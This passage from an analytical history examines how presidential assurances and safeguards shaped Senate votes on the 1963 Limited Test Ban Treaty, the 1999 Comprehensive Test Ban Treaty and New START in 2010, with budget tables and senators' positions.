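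He also confirmed that the treaty would not imply recognition of East Germany. He promised "all necessary action" if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops were still stationed, to get around the treaty. This fell well short of the demand by Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, that Moscow withdraw the troops as a condition of ratification. Under questioning from colleagues, Goldwater admitted that he would vote against the treaty even if the Russians left.

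Kennedy's last assurance was that the United States would continue developing nuclear explosives underground for peaceful purposes, such as engineering work, and, if they proved useful, would seek international agreement to use them in the atmosphere. This was the only assurance that could have led to a looser treaty. Kennedy could promise only to seek agreement, because any amendment needed the consent of a majority of the parties, including the Soviet Union and Britain.

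Kennedy described the letter as a restatement, and it contained little new policy. His August message had already covered testing, laboratories and readiness. But the letter put those promises in one place, over his signature, at the request of both parties' leaders. Fulbright presented it to the Senate as confirmation from the highest authority of what his committee had already heard.

### Which senators did the assurances persuade?

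Readiness mattered to Dirksen. When Senator Carl Curtis, a Nebraska Republican, questioned him after the speech about the fears he had tried to calm, Dirksen replied that his own misgivings had come in large measure from not knowing how ready the United States was and how vigorously it would maintain that readiness. But he gave several other reasons for his vote. His party's 1960 platform had called for an early agreement to end atmospheric tests. Eighty-nine countries had signed the treaty, and a refusal would give Khrushchev a propaganda victory. He also spoke at length about Hiroshima, and said he would not like his tombstone to record that he had known what happened there and "did not take a first step".

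The timing also makes it hard to argue that Dirksen gave his vote in exchange for the letter. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1963) reported that he had announced his support while the letter was still on its way. He expected it to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators. He may have received Kennedy's assurance at the meeting and needed the letter mainly to show to others.

Curtis objected by asking whether, if a man fears that his house is on fire, it is better to calm him or to find out whether the house is burning. Dirksen agreed that one should find out, but said a fire was easier to check. Kennedy's assurances did not make Soviet cheating less likely, except perhaps through better detection, and they did not show whether the country needed atmospheric tests. They were more useful to a senator who thought the treaty's risks were tolerable as long as the United States stayed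 prepared.

Senator Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, expected the Soviet Union to break the treaty eventually but voted for it anyway. When he declared his support on 11 September, he cited the president's assurances that underground tests would continue and that the country would stay ready to resume the kinds of tests the treaty banned. He valued even a short pause in atmospheric testing because it would reduce fallout.

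Senator Frank Lausche of Ohio, another Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion from the same expectation. During the hearings he had gone through a long list of Soviet violations with Rusk, an exchange printed in the Congressional Record (1963) for 19 September. Rusk did not dispute the list, but answered that the Soviet Union would probably comply for the present, because others would likely detect a violation and because signing had already worsened its quarrel with China. He said the Senate should therefore ask whether the treaty protected American interests if Moscow cheated. Rusk thought it did, but Lausche voted no. So did Senator Willis Robertson of Virginia, who cited what he had learned about the military consequences.

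On 24 September the Senate consented to the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The one absent senator, Clair Engle of California, was recovering from a brain operation and sent word that he would have voted yes, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it.

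The Congressional Research Service credits the assurances with securing Dirksen's support, "and with it, that of the Senate". The claim about Dirksen fits his speech, though he had other reasons too. The claim about the Senate is harder to establish, because the treaty received 14 more votes than it needed and many senators might have voted yes without a letter. In May, a group of senators led by Thomas Dodd of Connecticut had already proposed going further than Kennedy eventually did. They wanted the United States to offer Moscow a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests and, if Moscow refused, to stop such tests unilaterally.

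The individual senators' roles also fit the endorser theory imperfectly. Stennis, who had studied the military questions for a year, and Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, both opposed the treaty. Dirksen, whose support received far more attention, told the Senate that he was no expert and had never served on that committee. He asked where the country should turn if not to its own military chiefs. The Chiefs probably supplied the expert endorsement in 1963, and Dirksen made it easier for other Republicans to follow it.

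### Underground testing continues for 29 years

The administration kept the first promise from the start. Around the time of Kennedy's letter, the Atomic Energy Commission set off two more underground explosions in Nevada. A later breach would have been hard to identify, because neither the Chiefs nor Kennedy had specified a number of tests. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record at the time, but Kennedy had not promised to match that pace.

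In 1971 Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, said that the test programme since 1963 had given the country fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable its missiles were during launch and re-entry. He credited the programme with making the submarine-launched Poseidon and land-based Minuteman III missiles far more effective against defended targets. Without it, he added, an effective missile defence would most likely have been impossible.

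Walske's list closely matches the questions Stennis had asked in May 1963 about missile defence, penetration and survival. Stennis had wondered whether only atmospheric tests could answer them, but underground tests seem to have done much to answer them. However, Walske was defending a programme he was responsible for. He also compared it with no testing at all, so his statement does not show what the laboratories would have learned from continued atmospheric tests.

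The statement helps explain why the promise lasted. Underground tests gave the armed services better missiles and gave the laboratories work. The treaty had also ended most fallout, which was the public's most visible reason to object, and Kimball and Boese write that this unexpectedly weakened the pressure for a complete ban.

Congress ended underground nuclear testing after the Cold War with a 1992 moratorium, which it attached to an appropriations act for energy and water projects. The last American test took place that September, and there had been no others by 2009. Kennedy had told the Senate that underground tests would continue until a more comprehensive treaty became possible, but they stopped four years before governments signed one.

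### Laboratories and monitoring

The laboratories kept much of what the second safeguard had promised them even after nuclear testing ended. When Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993, it said the programme should preserve the country's essential knowledge and skills in nuclear weapons, from designing warheads to certifying them. The Joint Chiefs had asked for almost the same thing thirty years earlier. The armed services still needed people who understood the warheads, and the end of testing arguably made those people harder to replace.

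Monitoring also kept its supporters, because senators who distrusted the Soviet Union wanted to catch it cheating and those who favoured test bans needed good detection to defend them. Intelligence about foreign weapons is useful even without a treaty. In the safeguards of 1990, the Senate turned the Chiefs' single demand into two, one for detecting nuclear explosions and one for wider intelligence on nuclear programmes.

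In 1963 Kennedy promised to seek more freedom for peaceful nuclear explosions. But the treaty of 1976 put them under the same cap as weapon tests, so that neither side could pass off a weapon test as a civil explosion.

### The decline of atmospheric readiness

Unlike the other promises, readiness to test in the atmosphere required the government to pay for something it hoped never to use. The Chiefs had asked for facilities and resources as well as the legal right to test. The government had to keep people and equipment available for experiments with no set date, an arrangement Kennedy had earlier called unworkable in a free society.

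The success of underground testing also weakened the case for staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. In 1963, that readiness had protected the country against two risks, a Soviet violation and the possibility that underground tests would yield too little information. The second risk had largely disappeared by the early 1970s. Prompt readiness was also expensive, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a return to atmospheric tests would probably have been politically unpopular.

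In January 1976, President Gerald Ford reduced the safeguard to a "basic capability" and removed the word "promptly". The Chiefs' version had provided for resuming tests if national security required it or if the Soviets abrogated the treaty. Ford's version kept only the first condition. It omitted Soviet abrogation, the danger that had most concerned Dirksen, who had made Kennedy put the right to resume tests "forthwith" in writing. Dirksen had died in 1969, and Kennedy's letter gave no other senator a means of enforcing it.

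No armed service was waiting for a weapon that required atmospheric testing, and the laboratories could do most of their work underground. The Senate endorsed Ford's weaker wording in 1990, and in 1993 Congress barred spending on even the basic capability to resume atmospheric testing. Any senator who voted for the treaty in 1963 because of the promise of prompt readiness got that readiness for about twelve years at most.

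## Why did safeguards not save the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999?

The treaty banned all nuclear explosions, so President Clinton could not repeat Kennedy's 1963 promise of vigorous underground testing. He offered stockpile stewardship instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the substitute, and the directors of the weapons laboratories accepted it with conditions. On 12 October 1999 the Senate added the safeguards to its resolution of ratification without objection, but it rejected the treaty the next day.

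### Clinton's six safeguards

On 11 August 1995, with negotiations still under way, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "zero yield" treaty, one that banned all nuclear explosions, however small. He presented the safeguards as conditions for US participation in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (Clinton, 1995). He attached them again when he sent the signed treaty to the Senate in September 1997. The table summarises the 1997 wording, from the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*.

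| Safeguard | What the United States would do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run a stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments | Keep high confidence in the safety and reliability of warheads |
| B | Maintain modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes | Attract and keep scientists |
| C | Maintain the basic capability to resume banned tests | Be ready if the treaty stopped binding the country |
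| D | Continue research on monitoring | Detect violations better |
| E | Keep developing intelligence on nuclear programmes worldwide | Know what other countries have and are building |
| F | Be prepared to withdraw and test if officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon | Provide a way out if stewardship failed |

The Congressional Research Service points out that Safeguards A, B, C and F all serve the same goal, confidence in American warheads. Clinton admitted in his announcement that existing monitoring systems would not reliably detect very small tests, and Safeguard D dealt with that weakness.

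Stewardship was the expensive part of the safeguards, and Biden described it to the Senate as a ten-year programme costing $45 billion. Each year, he said, the laboratories withdrew and examined 11 warheads of each of the nine types in service, and took one of the 11 apart. Scientists compared the results with data from more than 1,000 past tests and used computers to predict how ageing parts would behave. In Nevada they also ran subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments kept the test site's staff in practice, which helped to meet Safeguard C.

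### How Safeguard F would have worked

The treaty already let any party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which each country defines for itself. Clinton declared that a safe and reliable stockpile was one of those interests, so that a later president who needed to test would have legal grounds to withdraw.

Under his version of the procedure, the secretaries of defence and energy would take advice from the directors of the three weapons laboratories, the commander of US Strategic Command (who is responsible for the nuclear forces) and the Nuclear Weapons Council (on which the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department sit). If the secretaries then told the president that they could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence, he "would be prepared", in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from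 the treaty and test.

The version that Biden put before the Senate in 1999 was stricter. It required the secretaries to report by 31 December each year on whether the stockpile was safe and reliable "to a high degree of confidence", and it gave the president 30 days to pass their report to Congress. If they could not certify the stockpile, they had to recommend whether to resume testing. They had to give their reasons and include any minority views, which would have made it hard to hide a laboratory director's dissent. A president who found testing necessary then had to consult the Senate and withdraw from the treaty.

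Safeguard F left the decision to withdraw with the president, although Biden told his colleagues that the president "doesn't have a choice" once the laboratories refuse to certify. The president had a duty to withdraw only after determining that tests were necessary, and the laboratory directors could advise the secretaries but not overrule them. A senator who trusted future presidents could see the safeguard as a reliable exit, but one who expected them to put off an unpopular decision had less reason to rely on it. Clinton said in 1995 that he did not think he or any later president would have to use it.

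Even after withdrawing from the treaty, the United States could not have tested at once. National policy in 2009 was to be able to test within 24 months, so preparations in Nevada would probably have taken much longer than the six months' notice required for withdrawal.

### The experts' conditional support

The Senate held three days of hearings in the week before the vote. On 6 October, General Shelton gave the Joint Chiefs' endorsement, conditional on the safeguards. Four of his predecessors also backed the treaty, according to a list printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000).

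The laboratory directors were more hesitant. They told the Armed Services Committee on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters". Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, then asked each director whether he could rely on stewardship as a substitute for testing if Safeguard F were in place. According to the transcript that Biden read into the Congressional Record (1999), Paul Robinson of Sandia said he would accept it. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore said yes, but added that judging the treaty was the senators' job. John Browne of Los Alamos said yes, provided there were sustained resources and Safeguard F.

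For these officials, the safeguards served the same purpose as the Chiefs' conditions had in 1963. The directors could vouch for the stockpile without claiming certainty because the package offered a remedy if they were wrong. In a joint statement the next day, they said that a "fully supported and sustained" programme would preserve the deterrent without tests, and that Safeguard F provided for withdrawal if it did not.

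The directors' support did not reassure the treaty's opponents. Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, noted that the directors worked for the executive branch and had endorsed the treaty only after much pressing, at a hearing where the secretary of energy also testified. Senator John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had asked them when the new stewardship tools would be ready. Browne and Tarter expected to be in the best position between 2005 and 2010, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years. Biden replied that the programme was already working and would improve as new equipment arrived.

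Opponents also had their own experts, who were independent of the president. On 6 October the Senate received a letter against the treaty from six former secretaries of defence, James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird. They wrote that without tests, confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline". Senators could therefore find expert support for either position. The serving Chiefs had also faced critics in 1963, but far fewer of them were former cabinet members.

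### Helms accepts the amendment

The resolution that reached the floor contained the treaty but none of the safeguards. Under an agreement of 1 October, each party's leader could offer one amendment, and the Democrats had to use theirs to restore Clinton's safeguards. Biden presented it on 12 October on behalf of Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader. Robinson had testified that the Senate should formalise them in its resolution, and the amendment made all six safeguards binding on the president.

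Biden expected a fight over the safeguards amendment. He said that nobody would want the treaty without the safeguards, and that only someone who did not want the treaty to work would vote against them. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading opponent of the treaty, complimented Biden on his explanation, said "We do not have any problem with the safeguards," and asked the Senate to adopt the amendment by unanimous consent.

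This led Biden to reserve the right to object to his own amendment because he did not want to lose the 91 minutes of debate remaining on it. Helms let him move that time to debate on the treaty itself, and the amendment passed without a roll call.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, voting "present". Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, and fifty Republicans and one independent voted against. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* puts the shortfall at 19 votes, measured against 67. Because only 99 senators voted yes or no, the two-thirds threshold was 66 and the shortfall was 18.

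### Was testing irreplaceable?

Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, supported stockpile stewardship but opposed the treaty. In the debate of 8 October (Congressional Record, 1999), he said that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems found after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, according to a 1987 Livermore report, the laboratories had discovered the problem only because they were still testing. Kyl welcomed better computers and experiments, but he did not think they could find every such fault.

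Helms added that the United States had once tried to remanufacture two warheads, the W52 and the W68, relying on simulations. When the laboratories tested them, both fell well short of the predicted explosive power. He and Kyl also said that only one of the nine weapon types had every available safety feature, and that engineers could not add the missing features to the other eight without tests.

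These examples come from decades when the laboratories could test whenever they were unsure, so they do not show what scientists could have done without testing. Biden had some evidence that they could manage. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, had written in 1997 that his staff had found several problems since 1992 that they would once have investigated with a nuclear test. He wrote that they had instead used calculations, laboratory experiments and old test data, and were confident enough to certify the stockpile. But this experience covered only five years, which did not settle the opponents' worries about the stockpile over decades.

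Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, raised an objection that better stewardship could not have met. In *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, Spring (1999) observed that the safeguards protected the safety and reliability of existing weapons but not their military effectiveness. A warhead might work exactly as designed and still be useless against a new kind of hardened missile silo. Safeguard F would not allow withdrawal in that case, because officials could truthfully certify the warhead as safe and reliable. Spring argued that Clinton could not add effectiveness to the list without admitting that the country would eventually need to leave the treaty.

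Senators who reasoned this way wanted the nuclear testing that the treaty banned, and no promise outside the treaty could give them that. This is how Helms could accept every safeguard and still lead the opposition.

The belief that the country must always be able to test does not explain all 51 votes against the treaty so well. On 12 October, 62 senators, including the Republicans John Warner of Virginia, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Pete Domenici of New Mexico, wrote to the two party leaders that they would prefer to delay the vote. The Senate had only 45 Democrats, so at least 17 of the signers were not Democrats. Senators who held that belief had little to gain from delay. Some of the 17 may have been open to a bargain, though others perhaps only wanted to spare the country an embarrassing defeat.

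### An offer that was already policy

Senators could vote against the treaty in 1999 without losing any of the six safeguards. The stockpile stewardship programme was under way, the laboratories were already certifying the stockpile each year, and the intelligence agencies would keep monitoring foreign weapons programmes whatever the Senate did. The bargain that Kreps and colleagues model could not work in this case, because it requires that senators lose the promised programme if they vote no.

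The amendment would have turned a president's policy into a legally binding condition. But it could not guarantee funding for stockpile stewardship, so it would have offered little to a senator worried about that funding.

The amendment's easy passage is good evidence that it won the treaty no votes. Helms conceded it in a few sentences and asked in return only that the debate move on. Ten years later, the Congressional Research Service similarly warned that wide support for safeguards would not automatically become support for the treaty. It expected such support in any new debate because safeguards were general statements about things most senators already favoured.

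Still, an old offer can be useful, as Kennedy's letter was to Dirksen in 1963. But Dirksen was already close to supporting the treaty, while most Republicans in 1999 needed reasons to change their minds and may not have been looking for any. Restating policy is much more likely to reassure a senator who is leaning towards yes than to move one who is leaning towards no.

### No senator had set the price

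Clinton settled the safeguards with his own officials, but his administration never completed a second bargain with a Republican senator who could speak for doubtful colleagues. In August 1995 he thanked the secretaries of state, defence and energy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency for their part in the review. The Chiefs and the laboratories still stood by their bargain with Clinton in 1999.

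Senators had agreed or voted on 28 conditions for an earlier treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, before its resolution reached the floor. Biden complained that there had been no such negotiation over the test ban. A senator who has won a condition can tell colleagues what it fixes and why the treaty is now acceptable. No Republican could do that with the six safeguards, because none had asked for them. At the hearing on 7 October, Biden reminded the Foreign Relations Committee that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in 1963, had joined Democrats in supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the Republican leader in 1999, Trent Lott of Mississippi, was working to defeat the new treaty.

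Lugar, Warner and Domenici could plausibly have endorsed the treaty. Warner chaired the Armed Services Committee, Lugar was a senior member of Foreign Relations, and Domenici represented New Mexico, home to the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. All three signed the letter asking for delay and then voted no. The terms any of them would have accepted are unknown. Warner publicly called for evidence that was overwhelming and "beyond a reasonable doubt", which no defence programme could have supplied.

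Later proposals suggest what negotiators might have discussed. In January 2001 General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended to Clinton that the administration and the Senate jointly review the treaty ten years after ratification and every ten years after that. If serious doubts remained after a review, the president would be prepared to withdraw. The proposal addressed the concerns of senators who disliked a permanent ban, which Schlesinger had criticised in his testimony. It came fifteen months after the 1999 vote, and the Senate never voted on it.

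### The timetable and party discipline

For two years Helms had refused to take up the treaty until the administration sent him two unrelated sets of agreements, on missile defence and on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter calling for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up Senate business. Lott, confident that he had the votes to defeat the treaty, surprised the Democrats by offering a quick vote. They accepted because the alternative was no vote until the next Congress.

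The agreement bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee and allowed 14 hours of general debate, plus four on each party's amendment. The White House compared this with earlier treaties:

| Treaty | Days of committee hearings | Days on the Senate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 8 | 18 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 23 | 9 |
| START I | 19 | 5 |

In 1999 the Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings on the treaty. The Senate voted twelve days after agreeing to take it up, which left almost no time to find out what doubtful Republicans wanted, let alone draft it and get the administration to approve it.

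The schedule cannot be the main cause of the defeat, because Lott proposed it when he already expected to win. Clinton complained afterwards that many Republicans had committed themselves before they heard a single witness. Lott likewise said that his party had been "doing our work" and checking the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reports that critics thought the White House had lobbied too little over the previous two years and had not taken Republican objections seriously. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma said that any Democrat could have blocked the scheduling agreement, and that Clinton and his officials had been demanding a prompt vote.

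Once both leaders saw that the treaty would fail, they tried to postpone the vote. Republicans demanded that Clinton request a delay in writing and promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. He made the request on 11 October but refused the promise, fearing that it would limit his options in a diplomatic emergency. Republicans feared that without that promise he would use the treaty against them in the 2000 election. Lott and Daschle reached a tentative compromise, but changing the schedule required every senator's consent, and a few conservatives, including Helms, Kyl and Inhofe, objected.

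The Democrats' last resort was a motion to take the treaty off the calendar, which needed only a simple majority. The day before, 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a delay. Lott did not approve of Republicans supporting the motion, and it failed by 55 votes to 45. At least 17 signers must therefore have voted against a motion that would have delayed the treaty. This is the clearest sign of party discipline in the record, though the vote was on procedure and does not show how they judged the treaty.

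Partisanship explains only part of the opposition. John Deutch, Clinton's former CIA director, joined Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft in writing that the scientific case for maintaining the stockpile without tests had not been made. James Woolsey, another of Clinton's CIA directors, also opposed the treaty, according to Helms.

More time would probably have helped, but perhaps not enough. Even if the 62 signers had included every senator who voted yes, and months of negotiation had persuaded all of them to support the treaty, it would still have been five votes short of 67. There may have been enough convinced opponents to block it on their own, and the remaining Republicans could have everything the safeguards offered while still voting no.

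### Stewardship after the defeat

The six conditions lapsed when the Senate rejected the treaty, but most of the work they described continued. Clinton said within hours that the United States would keep its moratorium on testing. George W. Bush, then the leading Republican candidate to succeed him, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. The laboratories therefore still had to maintain the warheads without explosive tests, and Congress still had to fund that work.

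Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship from fiscal year 1996 through 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, compared with $4.5 billion a year in the plan Biden described. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Annual appropriations grew by an average of 5.2 percent. The secretaries of defence and energy also continued their yearly reports, and by 2009 they had told the president 13 times that the weapons were safe and reliable without nuclear tests.

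Engineers also made progress on the remanufacturing problem that Helms had raised. Barry Hannah, who had chaired the group overseeing refurbishment of the W76, the most numerous warhead in the stockpile, said his team kept as close as possible to the original design. When they did not fully understand how a part had been made, they copied the old process as exactly as they could. Hannah was describing his own project, but his account suggests that careful copying could avoid some of the changes that opponents thought only a test could validate.

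Other parts of the package did less well. Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, spoke of a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers, which Safeguard B was meant to prevent. One of the main types of seismometer in a global network that helps detect underground explosions had been out of production for ten years. A treaty with binding conditions might have drawn more attention to these failings, but the conditions' vague wording would have made a breach hard to prove.

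### The safeguards proposed in 2009

President Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification of the treaty "immediately and aggressively". The 1999 safeguards for the American arsenal all concerned research and testing, and the Congressional Research Service suggested adding two more, one for the plants that build warheads and one for the management of nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs had not needed to ask for either in 1963, when the country was adding new missiles, submarines and factories. But by 2009 one plant still depended on a steam system from 1954, and in 2007 a bomber had flown between air bases with six nuclear-armed missiles that nobody knew were aboard.

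The research service also listed ways to make the promises measurable. To keep their skills, crews could prepare a test shaft every year, lower a dummy device into it and seal it. Factories could build small batches of new warheads that the armed forces would never deploy. Laboratory and plant directors could testify to Congress annually, alongside people who disagreed with them. A president who wanted to withdraw from the treaty could be required to ask Congress at the same time to approve specific tests.

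Some of these measures would have reduced support among people who saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament. But Democrats were seven or eight votes short of two-thirds, and a package they were comfortable with was unlikely to attract enough Republicans. Mitch McConnell, by then the Republican leader, said that only tests or a new generation of warheads could ensure the stockpile's safety. The treaty banned tests, so by his reasoning new warheads were the obvious thing to ask for. Obama never brought the treaty to a vote.

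### American testing policy since October 2025

In October 2025 President Donald Trump directed the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, carries out such tests, and that it tests weapons all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others thought it concerned missiles, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

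Trump said he did not want the United States to be the only country that did not test, and he named Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan as countries that did, according to a Russian newspaper report, MK.ru's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). Safeguard F instead tied a return to testing to doubts about American warheads. The 1999 conditions never took effect, so they do not restrict him. Experts consulted for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

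On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons complex, set off an explosion in a Nevada tunnel. The blast used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers and was not nuclear, according to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. It imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country hides a nuclear blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity that weakens the seismic signal. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting the secret tests that China is alleged to conduct. Clinton had promised this kind of research under Safeguard D.

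The United States has signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but has not ratified it. Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi about conventional explosive work in Nevada.

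## What did the administration promise for New START in 2010?

No Republican had asked for Clinton's safeguards in 1999, but Republicans set their terms for New START while negotiators were still working on it. In December 2009, all 40 Republican senators and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut independent, wrote to President Obama that further cuts called for a funded modernization programme, "beginning in earnest in your 2011 budget". The 41 signers had more than enough votes to block a treaty.

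Senator John Thune of South Dakota quoted the letter a year later, in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010). He said the administration had known all along that modernization was an "absolute prerequisite" for the reductions. Section 1251 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2010 required a report to Congress on how the president would maintain the warheads, renew the complex that makes them, and keep up the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

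### The plan of May 2010

Obama's first step, in February 2010, was to request $7 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration's weapons work in fiscal year 2011, $624 million (nearly 10 percent) more than the year before. Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency, said he would "have killed for that budget" (Reif 2010, *New START and Nuclear Modernization*).

The Section 1251 report followed on 13 May. It projected $80 billion over ten years for the weapons complex and, according to *The New START Treaty*, "well over $100 billion" for delivery systems.

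The larger sum contained less that was new. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, told a senator in writing that it covered maintaining and upgrading existing bombers, missiles and submarines. It also covered a replacement for the Ohio-class submarine, which the Pentagon had begun to fund the year before. It did not include a new bomber, land-based missile or cruise missile, because the armed forces were still studying those. Critics complained that the plan committed the administration to only one new delivery system. Chilton replied that the existing forces would last through the treaty's term and that there was time to decide on the others.

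Most of the $100 billion would therefore pay for forces the United States already intended to keep. The Senate argued mainly about the $80 billion for the complex.

### What Kyl asked for

Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had argued against the test ban in 1999, was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate by 2010. Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee told colleagues that Kyl had focused on nuclear policy for a couple of decades. He said none of the nuclear weapons facilities was in Arizona, so "this is not home cooking by Jon Kyl." The administration had good reason to court Kyl, because he had the expertise that the model by Kreps and colleagues expects of an endorser, and no obvious local interest that might make other senators discount his advice.

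On 4 August Kyl told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged. He denied setting a price for his support. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010), he wanted Congress to appropriate extra funds and the administration to show senators its budget plans, because he feared a programme that would "go for a while and peter out". At the time, Richard Lugar of Indiana was the only Republican who had publicly pledged to vote for the treaty, and the Foreign Relations Committee had just postponed its vote until September.

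Kyl denied naming a price for his vote and described the spending as a national need, which left him free to accept the money and vote no. If he had named a price, the administration could have expected his vote once it paid.

The administration responded first through the stopgap budget. If Congress has not passed its regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it usually passes a temporary law that funds programmes at the previous year's level. Such a law would have delayed the increase Obama had requested in February. In late September, after a strong push from the administration, Congress made an exception and funded the weapons complex at the level of the 2011 request. Reif, who wrote for an arms control organisation that favoured the treaty, called this unprecedented. The law ran only until December, so it could have provided no more than about a fifth of the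 extra $624 million. But Congress had voted this money, unlike the sums projected for later years.

On 17 November the administration sent Congress an updated Section 1251 report. It added $4.1 billion for fiscal years 2012 to 2016, including $600 million for 2012, and raised the ten-year total for the complex to just over $85 billion. Officials also prepared the 2012 budget request early so that doubtful senators could see it months before its normal release in February.

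Kyl had obtained about half of his upper figure and an early view of the budget. The directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee's leaders that they were "very pleased" with the update and believed the proposed budgets would sustain the arsenal at the treaty's limits with "adequate confidence and acceptable risk".

### How much of the money was new?

Alexander had the November projections printed in the Congressional Record (2010). The table sets them beside the May plan, in billions of dollars.

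| Fiscal year | May plan | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 2014 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 2015 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 2017 | 8.9 | 8.9–9.0 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 9.2–9.3 |
| 2019 | 8.7 | 9.4–9.6 |
| 2020 | 8.8 | 9.4–9.8 |
| Total | 80.0 | 85.4–86.2 |

The size of the concession depends on the starting point. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and managed the treaty on the floor, said that Obama had raised a ten-year budget from $70 billion to over $85 billion. He did not explain the $70 billion, but ten years of funding at the 2011 request would equal that amount. Kyl seems to have used a similar baseline, since he described the May plan as a $10 billion programme and said the administration then added $4 billion to $6 billion.

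Kerry's figure of $15 billion is a reasonable estimate of the real growth in the plan. The May projections were in then-year dollars, which include expected inflation. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the government would have needed about $71 billion over ten years just to maintain the purchasing power of the 2010 budget of $6.4 billion. The increase looks larger when measured against $64 billion, the cost of ten years at the 2010 level, because that total leaves out inflation. Only about $5 billion to $6 billion of the $15 billion came after Kyl's request in August.

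Kyl argued that even this overstated the gain, because a quarter of the $4.1 billion would cover a pension shortfall rather than work on weapons or buildings. The table that Alexander submitted supports his figure, with $0.2 billion a year from 2012 to 2016 for growth in contractors' pension costs. Kyl still welcomed the pension money, because he expected the agency to take the same amount from its modernization accounts without it.

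In the November report, the administration described the increase in the total as a corrected estimate based on better information. Engineers had made progress on the designs of two large new buildings, and officials understood more about which warheads needed refurbishment. Kyl largely agreed. He objected to news stories that portrayed the $4 billion as an offer that ought to satisfy him, and he said the sum did not begin to cover the cost of the facilities.

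Senator Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican who opposed the treaty, said it had no chance until Obama agreed to billions for modernization, and he asked why the country should need "backroom trading" to maintain its own weapons. Bob Corker of Tennessee, a Republican who supported the treaty, agreed with Kyl that the treaty and modernization were separate matters, but he had no doubt that "we would not have the modernization commitments we have in hand today" without the treaty.

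Corker's account fits the timing better. An administration that only had new cost estimates could have waited for its February budget, or left some needs unfunded as earlier administrations had. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates told senators in June 2010 that he had spent four springs asking Congress for this money and now had his first fair chance to get it. Tom D'Agostino, who ran the weapons complex, called the plans essential whether or not the Senate approved the treaty, but Gates's experience suggests that Congress did not always fund what officials considered essential.

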